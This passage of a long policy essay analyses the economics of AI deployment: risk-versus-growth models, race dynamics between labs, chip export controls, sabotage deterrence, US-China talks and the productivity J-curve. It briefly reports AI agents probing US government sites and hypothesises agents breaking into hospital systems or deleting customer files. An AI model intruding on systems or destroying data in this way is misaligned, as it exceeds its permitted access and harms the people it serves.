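| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times as high | 2% |

With γ at 1, the society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for enormous wealth. With γ at 2, a value many economists would consider ordinary, it stops after less than five years. The caution largely disappears if AI also makes people live much longer. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption, so even a cautious society would accept a larger risk to get them.

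Jones assumes that everyone knows the yearly risk and that waiting does not reduce it. His result therefore concerns how much AI to use, and cannot by itself justify a pause for safety research. But the formula shows how valuable such research could be. If the research halved the yearly risk, g/δ would rise to 20, and the society with γ at 2 would keep using AI until it was three times as rich, instead of 1.6 times.

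### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In practice, nobody knows the risk in advance. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) assumes that harms become known as time passes, and finds that society should adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as it learns more. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes that people discover harms mainly by using AI, so slower adoption delays their discovery.

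An invented example shows why the assumption matters so much. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being harmful. At full scale, it produces a gain of 10 units a year if it is good and a loss of 30 units a year if it is harmful. The planning period is ten years, and one year is enough to find out whether the technology is good or harmful, if the method of learning works. The table gives the average total.

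| Policy for the first year | Waiting reveals the harm | Only use reveals it, and use is irreversible | Only use reveals it, and use is reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 20 | 20 | 74 |
| No use | 72 | 18 | 66 |
| Use at a tenth of full scale | 66.8 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

In the first two columns, society cannot reduce its use of a technology once it has increased it. If waiting reveals whether the technology is harmful, society should wait, because it then adopts the technology only if it is good. If only use reveals this, waiting wastes a year and leaves society with the same gamble, so a small trial is much better. If society can also withdraw a harmful technology, full use is best, because a bad first year is a smaller loss than a year without the benefits.

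The incidents of 2026 give some support to Gans. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its earlier evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations from these failures. But this limited use was closer to the small trial in the table than to full use, and the September pause also uncovered flaws without any public release.

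Whether AI use is reversible depends on the harm. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot undo a theft of medical records or take back a model that other people have downloaded. Giving Astra's most dangerous functions to a few testers first is a sensible compromise when both kinds of learning matter, though a small group will probably miss some problems that millions of users would find.

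### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in one model. A firm decides each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society. The firm learns at least as much about it as the regulator does, but cares more about the gains than society does, or less about the harms.

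The regulator could tax the technology, set one permanent limit on its scale, or set a speed limit on how much the firm can add each period. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a speed limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the firm knows or exactly what the firm wants. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it controlled the firm, and changes the limit as new evidence comes in.

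The proof compares the limit with the worst case, in which the firm knows nothing that the regulator does not, so the regulator cannot do better than the path it would have chosen itself. If the firm knows more and goes slower, society also benefits, because evidence that worries a firm with too little concern for harm would worry society even more. If the firm learns good news, it must still obey the limit, so society loses some benefits but does no worse than the guarantee.

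Among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon later. A regulator who promises a harsh penalty may prefer to drop it once the firm has already scaled up, and the firm may expect this and ignore the threat. (The proof of this second result requires a finite number of possible technology levels.)

Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider time for safety research by letting a bad technology become good at some rate. This rate falls or stays the same as the technology grows, since harm may be harder to fix at a larger scale. A speed limit is still the best policy, but waiting is now useful for two reasons.

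The result supports limits that change with the evidence over a ban of fixed length. It does not give the right speed, which depends on quantities nobody has measured. Protecting against the worst case can also mean giving up a lot if the worst case is unlikely. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out what happens if that firm slows down and a rival does not.

### Deaths during a delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people alive now. All of them will eventually die without much better medicine, so he counts the deaths that a delay fails to prevent as well as those a catastrophe would cause.

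About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would result in about as many expected deaths as a 0.75% chance of killing everyone. The delay would be justified only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

The first year of serious safety work could easily reduce the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. A reduction from 10% to 5% would save far more lives on average than the delay would lose. But each further year might achieve less, and once the yearly reduction fell below 0.75 points, people alive today would be better off going ahead. For many settings of his model, Bostrom recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system.

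The threshold depends on how quickly superintelligence would save lives. If clinical trials, factories and hospitals limited it to preventing only a tenth of deaths for the first several years, the early harm from a year's delay would be closer to that of a 0.075% risk of extinction, though each later cure would still arrive a year late. Counting future generations would also favour more delay, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a delay of a few years would harm them very little.

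### Whether accidents cause longer delays

Safety work may also bring benefits sooner if it prevents an accident that would stop development for longer than the work takes. Suppose one extra month of testing makes a serious accident five percentage points less likely. If the accident would stop development for two years, the testing takes one month but prevents an average of 1.2 months of delay, so it is worthwhile even for someone who cares only about speed. If the accident would stop development for only two weeks, the testing prevents less than a day of delay on average.

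Nuclear power is the usual example of a long stoppage. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident in 2011. None of them ran between September 2013 and August 2015, and more than half had still not restarted ten years after the accident. Japan burned more imported gas and coal instead. A safer plant at Fukushima would have kept much more nuclear power in use.

The American example is weaker than people often assume. Utilities ordered no new reactors for almost thirty years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but orders had already collapsed in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity slowed and construction costs rose. France went on building reactors after both Three Mile Island and the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986.

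An accident can also stop one product and leave the rest of an industry running. After two crashes killed 346 people, aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for about twenty months in much of the world, but airlines kept flying other aircraft. People may tolerate accidents more readily if they depend on a technology and have no good substitute. A society that used AI for most of its work might find it very hard to switch off.

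So far, developers have stopped work only briefly after AI incidents, and they did so voluntarily. American lawmakers have pressed laboratories to slow down, but President Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The argument that safety saves time therefore relies on accidents much worse than those of 2026. After such an accident, even careful developers could lose years because of somebody else's mistake. Germany permanently closed eight reactors within months of the Fukushima accident in Japan.

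## Competition between developers and between states

A developer that pauses for safety may lose customers, and perhaps its technical lead, to one that keeps going. Competition can therefore make developers less cautious about releasing dangerous models. But it also makes AI cheaper and gets it to users sooner, so its overall effect on the benefits could be positive or negative.

Companies compete mainly by offering customers something better or cheaper, and customers can gain even when some companies fail. States sometimes compete this way too, but they also try to keep resources such as chips from each other, and in the worst case they destroy those resources.

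### Lower prices and earlier releases

Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that, since 2023, the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year, and another that it has fallen 13-fold a year on average across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. Computing costs fall at least fourfold a year, so other causes have cut prices by up to a further factor of about three. Genewein and colleagues name price competition as one of these causes.

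Competition alone could not keep prices falling year after year. A company whose costs are a fifth of its price can cut the price fivefold before it starts to lose money, but only once, so a sustained fall has to come mostly from lower costs. Competition matters because it pushes companies to pass those savings on to customers, whereas a monopolist whose costs fell fourfold could leave its price unchanged.

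Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure because any company with enough chips can sell access to them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. A clear gap in scores remained in September 2026. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while Xiaomi reported about 46 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, one of the best open models. A hospital that can do without the latest model can run an open one on its own machines, and no developer can later raise the price or withdraw it.

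Competition also brings release dates forward. Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but did not release it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. Google's advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, which was embarrassing but harmless. Rushing the release of a model that can break into hospitals' computers would be much more worrying.

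### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

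A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that skill matters more relative to skipping precautions, because a team that drops every precaution gains only one point.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level, the gain and the loss are equal:

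s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because a team's recklessness does damage only if that team wins, and a team with many rivals probably won't win.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take bigger risks. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader only has to consider the team in second place. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would benefit from taking a bigger risk to overtake it.

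The table applies the formulas to μ = 2 and gives the chance of a disaster.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. Knowing that it is behind, or that a rival is close, gives a team a reason to take risks. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too. But if skill matters a great deal (μ = 6, with e at 0.5) and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is very likely to be strong enough to win without taking risks.

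These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or e for real laboratories. In the model, the winner takes everything and safety only slows a team down. In practice, companies earn money long before anyone wins the race, and an agent that deletes a customer's files hurts sales. Competition can therefore improve safety where customers notice the failures, but it is unlikely to reduce the risk of a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, because customers cannot see that risk when choosing a product.

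The result about information complicates the case for making laboratories more open, because outside inspectors could show each company how close its rivals are. But companies can't agree to slow down together if none of them can check what the others are doing, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can get in the way of such agreements.

### Anthropic's conditional pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

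The new condition resembles a rule that Armstrong and colleagues derive, in which a leader who knows its rivals' strength chooses a higher level of safety when its lead is larger. One reasonable argument for the condition is that if a careful company stops and a careless one a month behind does not, the careless one will soon have the most capable model, and the pause will have achieved little. But if every company reasons this way, none will have a large enough lead to stop in a close race, so the pledge is weakest when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

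Anthropic still paused some of its training for several weeks that summer, so a company may do more than it has promised. But even in a close race, a company can lose a few weeks without serious harm to its position.

### Secrecy, duplicated work and closed access

Rival laboratories keep their best methods secret, so they repeat each other's experiments. Suppose four laboratories each spend 100 units on research, and 60 of those units go to work that all four do. Together they spend 400 units but do only 220 units of distinct work, made up of the 60 they duplicate and 40 unique to each laboratory. If they shared results, they could do the same research for 45% less.

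Yet a laboratory with no rivals might spend much less. If it spent 200 units, the wasteful race would still produce slightly more knowledge. Repeated work also has some value, because a second laboratory may catch an error in the first one's result.

Competition can also lead developers to withdraw their models from products that people already use. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, a code editor, and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models, had bought Cursor. In 2025, Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude to the code editor Windsurf, which OpenAI was reportedly about to buy.

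Such decisions force programmers to change either their editor or their model, which probably takes only days or weeks of work because several companies sell good coding models. The same decision would do far more harm if it came from the only supplier of a model that a hospital or a bank relied on. A business that knows its supplier may become a rival also has a reason not to build its procedures around one model, which could slow the reorganisation that the largest benefits depend on.

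### Chip controls and supply in China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it began to consider licences case by case for the H200, a chip from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number that went to American customers for use in the United States, and that independent testers there had to examine the chips. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chip, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

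Few chips got through. Nvidia's sales to China under these licences came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its worldwide data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. By then much of the obstruction came from Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology. According to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and several major internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. In November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping these chips to China.

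An export ban does not necessarily reduce the world's computing power. If chip factories are working at full capacity, somebody else buys the chips that China cannot, so the benefits move from one country to another. The chips in Hong Kong are a worse loss because nobody is using them. Better hardware makes computing cheaper so quickly that a chip loses about a third of its value during a year in a warehouse.

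The shortage has not kept AI from spreading in China. The country's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, roughly twice as many as six months before. Chinese companies also make many of the best open-weight models. They have had to use computing power sparingly, and the founder of one, DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip bans were a bigger problem for him than money. The controls probably matter most for training the largest models and running agents on a large scale, and less for ordinary chatbots.

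The effect of American export controls on chips over a decade depends on how quickly China learns to make its own. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His government designed the controls, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, Chinese firms and hospitals will pay more for computing for years. If Chinese chipmakers catch up sooner, the controls may have helped to create a second large source of chips, which would eventually make AI cheaper everywhere.

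Some supporters of the controls on chip exports to China argue that a longer American lead leaves more time for safety. The race model partly supports this argument, since a leader with a bigger lead takes fewer risks. But the leader's safety level in the model is its lead divided by enmity, so controls that double both leave it unchanged. A leading American laboratory's closest competitor is also usually another American laboratory, and the controls don't lengthen its lead over that one.

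### Chips and models in other countries

Chinese companies could also get around the restrictions by renting American chips in other countries. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued a rule to prevent this (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 750 H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

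National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips that a data centre installed earlier, if the centre starts to rent them out in this way. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers computing that a data centre uses to train models for Chinese customers. A small Chinese firm can still rent a few hundred chips abroad to run a chatbot, but a Chinese laboratory cannot easily rent enough to train a leading model.

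The same rule adds a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which together have about 600 million people. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply a Malaysian university, but it can supply an American cloud company in the same city without one if it files reports. The university can still rent computing from the American company, but it will have less control over price and data and will depend on the US government not changing the rules again.

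The rule has been in force only since 19 November, so there are no figures yet for its effect on adoption. It also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip exports to most of the world but never took practical effect. The written restrictions on many other countries are therefore looser than before.

Restrictions apply to models as well as chips. OpenAI does not offer its products in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they are based. Competition between developers reduces the effect of these restrictions, because a company that cannot buy the best American model can download an open-weight model that is somewhat behind.

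Poorer countries would have trouble getting access even without these rules. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, at the University of Oxford, found in 2025 that little more than 30 countries had data centres with specialised AI chips. People elsewhere can use chatbots hosted abroad, but they are served last when computing power is scarce, and a licensing dispute between two larger countries can cut them off.

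### Military spending and war

Rivalry between states also diverts some of the gains from AI. Suppose two countries each gain 20 units of output a year from AI, and each spends 2 of them on military AI to keep up with the other. The balance of power stays the same, but each country loses a tenth of its gain.

Military spending sometimes benefits civilians later. In 1962 the American government bought nearly every integrated circuit that American firms produced, mostly for missiles and spacecraft, at an average price of about $50. By 1968 the average price was below $3 and most of the buyers were private. Military orders for AI chips are unlikely to have a similar benefit, because private demand is already enormous. If anything, the military would now compete with hospitals and universities for the same chips.

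A war over Taiwan would do far more damage. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the H200 and most other advanced AI chips. Xi Jinping brought up Taiwan's status when he met Donald Trump in November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost about 10% of world output. In the invented economy from the first section, that is 10 units, the same loss as a six-month delay of the whole gain from AI. The estimate does not include the deaths or the years needed to build new chip factories elsewhere.

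### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to control the race between states in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a country with far more powerful AI than anyone else could dominate or destroy its rivals, so the rivals would sabotage its project first, and that each country holds back because it knows this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think it already roughly describes the position of the great powers.

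The sabotage would start with spies collecting information about a rival's project, and hackers would then covertly spoil its training runs. If that failed, states could openly attack the project's power plants or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. To keep such a conflict limited, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that countries make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build large data centres away from cities. They also want governments to keep AI chips from terrorists and to make more chips at home. They oppose a secret government crash programme to build superintelligence, since rivals would probably discover it and respond.

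Deterrence works only if a country notices when its rival is close to a decisive advantage. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this would be very hard. Spies can count chips and measure electricity use, but a better algorithm doesn't need a new building or more power. A country could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one by mistake.

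Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, at the research organisation RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM requires a country to strike a rival that has not attacked anyone, based on a guess about what the rival's computers will soon be able to do. This makes it more like a preventive war, and the rival might attack in return.

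The history of Iran's nuclear programme supports some of these doubts. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around the end of 2009. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. The covert sabotage had delayed the programme but not stopped it, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran's nuclear sites. AI laboratories may be even harder to stop, because they can copy their software to another site in hours.

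Defenders of MAIM can fairly reply that countries will consider sabotage whether or not anyone theorises about it, so it is better to discuss the limits beforehand. Fear of an attack might also persuade governments to accept inspections. But even a successful threat would delay some benefits, and an attack meant to stop superintelligence could cut off the AI that schools and hospitals already use, because data centres that train models can also run them for customers.

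### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI by November, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) They also discussed a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. On 10 November, Bessent said the two governments had agreed to establish the channel and that he expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

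Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. China's published account says more vaguely that AI should always remain under human control. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two sides have agreed in principle to explore an incident channel, but its scope and operation are still unclear.

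Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. He suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into systems in the other country. The channel could be valuable in that case, because an accidental intrusion by an agent would look very much like the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

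The talks have not slowed the competition over chips. Washington announced its rule on rented computing three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together, partly because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

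### When rivalry between states speeds things up

Competition between states can also bring benefits sooner, because governments in a contest will pay for things they otherwise would not. For example, by 1941 researchers in Oxford had shown that penicillin could cure deadly infections, but they could make only tiny amounts. During the Second World War, the American government helped to pay for factories and coordinated the work of about twenty companies. American production rose more than 300-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 6.8 trillion in 1945.

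But the rivalry was between countries, and within the United States the government reduced competition. It allowed drug companies to share research, which antitrust law might otherwise have prevented, and this avoided much of the duplication in the example of the four laboratories. The armed forces also had first claim on penicillin, and American civilians could not buy it freely until March 1945. The war initially delayed their access, though they probably got the drug years earlier than they would have in peacetime.

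Penicillin already worked in patients when government money arrived. Production was holding it back, and a government can pay for factories. Rivalry with China should similarly help with the parts of AI that need money and permits. The American government's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, promises faster approval for data centres. But this doesn't help a new drug that needs a five-year trial unless the government also speeds up the trial. Rivalry may also weaken useful rules. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

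### Weighing speed against risk

In the hypothetical economy, a one-year delay was worthwhile if it made a catastrophe about five percentage points less likely. By the same calculation, which counts only output, a race that brought the whole gain forward by six months would be worthwhile if it added less than 2.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

Competition between developers clearly speeds the benefits of most of today's AI products on balance. A bad translation or a clumsy coding tool does limited damage, customers can switch to another supplier, and lower prices are worth a great deal. The balance changes when a single failure can hurt millions of people who never chose the product, and when each company believes that the first to finish will keep the rewards. Competition would then slow the benefits on balance unless the companies could agree on a minimum level of safety,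 or a government imposed one on all of them.

Rivalry between states speeds benefits when a government pays to produce something that civilians can also use and that was held back by a lack of money. Much of the current rivalry over AI consists of denying the other side chips and computing power. So far this has probably harmed China more than the rest of the world, and its effect on total output is likely to be small. The risk of war matters more. If the rivalry raised the chance of a war over Taiwan by ten percentage points, the expected loss of output would be 1 unit, equal to a delay of less than three weeks. But that figure covers only the first year of a war and excludes the loss of chip factories, which could hold back AI for years in every country.

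## Reorganising firms around AI

Competition gives companies cheaper and better AI, but they still have to work out how to use it. A tool that speeds up a task may not raise a company's output, because the company arranged its jobs, procedures and computer systems around the old speed. Rearranging them takes time and money, and official statistics miss much of that spending.

### From a faster task to more output

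A hypothetical insurance office has 30 staff. Ten summarise incoming claims, ten investigate them and ten approve payments, and each team can handle 100 claims a day. An AI tool then doubles the summary team's speed. Because the other two teams work no faster, the office still settles only 100 claims a day, and the summary team has half the day free.

If four of the ten summary writers move to the other teams, the office has six people summarising, 12 investigating and 12 approving, and can handle 120 claims a day. Doubling the speed of a third of the work then raises output by 20%, but four people must first learn a new job.

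The office could gain much more if the tool also sorted claims well enough for half of them to be paid immediately, without investigation or further approval. Each team would then need five people for every 100 claims a day, so the same 30 people could handle 200 claims a day, or 15 people could handle 100. This would require managers to decide which claims are safe to pay, programmers to change the payment system, and somebody to accept responsibility for the mistakes.

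Many companies seem unable to make the first of these changes. Peck reports that one executive at a private dinner had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company got for it. Others at the dinner thought they might have to redesign entire workflows. Some banks are holding off because they could be liable if an agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer did not want.

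### The electric motor

Factories went through a similar delay with electricity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). In 1900, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half (David, 1990, *The Dynamo and the Computer*).

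Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a line that Fortune (2026) applies to AI. In response to this puzzle, David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might well have said the same about electric dynamos.

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

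At first, factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. In 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and finally gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, usually on one floor of a lighter building, and change one department without shutting down the others.

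The table combines these dates with productivity figures from Devine and later electricity figures from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | About 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

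Output per hour rose by only 28% in the twenty years when electricity took over half of factory power, then by 72% in the next ten years, when factories were changing their layout. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to the old plants, which still worked well enough that replacing them was not profitable. Electricity from the regional utilities also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914.

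Electricity and a changed labour market both contributed to the surge in productivity. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause that affected the whole economy, but electricity and the new labour market both did. David and Wright think the combination made the decade exceptional.

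The forty-year wait is a poor forecast for AI, because an insurance office can change its procedures without waiting for a building to wear out. The order of events is more likely to carry over, with companies first fitting the new technology into their old way of working and getting most of the gain after they change how they work.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising also distorts productivity figures. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that a technology with many uses requires firms to invest in things that statisticians mostly do not count, such as new procedures and staff training. While firms are making these investments, the figures understate their productivity. Later the figures overstate it, because the investments help to produce output but are not counted as inputs.

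Suppose six of the insurance office's 30 staff spend two years designing and testing the modest version of the change, and the tool brings no gain until they finish.

| Year | Staff handling claims | Staff redesigning the work | Claims a day | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 and 2 | 24 | 6 | 80 | 20% lower |
| 3 onwards | 30 | 0 | 120 | 20% higher |

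Measured productivity follows a rough J shape on a graph, dipping and then rising above its old level. The office makes up for the lost claims only at the end of year 4.

In the first two years, the six people were producing something valuable, so true output stayed near 100. From year 3, the office relies on procedures that cost a lot to develop and will go out of date. If their loss of value and the interest on their cost are worth 10 claims a day, the office now uses 110 units of input to produce 120 units of output, so its total factor productivity has risen by about 9%, although the official figure is 20%.

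For computer hardware, software and research, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that true productivity in the United States was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap grew by about 0.3 percentage points a year, a noticeable but modest increase. Four years before ChatGPT was released, they also found a small but growing effect for AI.

They infer the value of the uncounted investments partly from share prices, because a dollar of installed software can add more than a dollar to a company's market value. Using the same method for AI now would be risky because investors may be overvaluing AI companies.

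Flat productivity is consistent with both the early part of a J-curve, before a boom, and AI having no effect. A better test is whether firms are paying for reorganisation and getting less measured output while they do it.

### How many firms and workers use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ more than tenfold between studies, partly because the studies ask different questions. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. About 10% said yes in September 2025, which *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) calculates was 68% higher than a year earlier. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure was 18% by the end of the year. Much of that increase must come from the new wording. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank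 of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the figure on the new question reached 22% about eight months later.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher figure of 78% for American firms. The researchers gave executives a list of technologies, and a list reminds people of uses they might otherwise forget. It included robots and image processing as well as language models, and a firm counted if it used any of them.

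| What the survey counts | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | About 10% |
| US firms using AI in any business function | End of 2025 | 18% |
| US firms using any AI technology on a list | November 2025 | 78% |
| US workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US working hours in which people use generative AI | November 2025 | Just under 6% |
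| Firms with over $1 billion in revenue scaling up AI agents | 2026 | 40% |
| Respondents reporting any effect of AI on profit | 2026 | 37% |

Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish report on Federal Reserve research, gives the figure for working hours. This figure is probably the most useful one for judging productivity, because a firm counts as an AI user even if only one employee asks a chatbot one question a week. Executives use AI for only about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28% do not use it at all.

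The last two rows come from the consulting firm McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. The share of large firms scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of respondents who reported any effect on profit before interest and tax did not change. This would be expected if firms were adding agents without changing much else. It could also mean that agents cost about as much as they save, or that a year is too short for an effect to show.

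### What firms and workers report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 89% said AI had had no effect on their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years, and the average reported effect was a gain of 0.29%.

That average is rough because executives chose between broad bands, and the researchers counted every gain below 5% as 2.5% and every larger one as 7.5%. A firm with a gain of half a per cent might easily have answered "no impact". If all the firms that gave this answer had gained half a per cent without noticing, the true average would be about 0.7%.

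The executives' answers show little sign of a J-curve dip. In all four countries, those who noticed an effect on productivity tended to report gains. Perhaps most firms have not started the expensive part of reorganising, or executives do not attribute the cost to AI.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and the Americans among them expect 2.3%. They have a good record of forecasting their own sales and staffing a year ahead, but that record comes from familiar business conditions. British executives raised their three-year forecast from 1.5% to 1.9% in less than a year, so the figure could easily change again.

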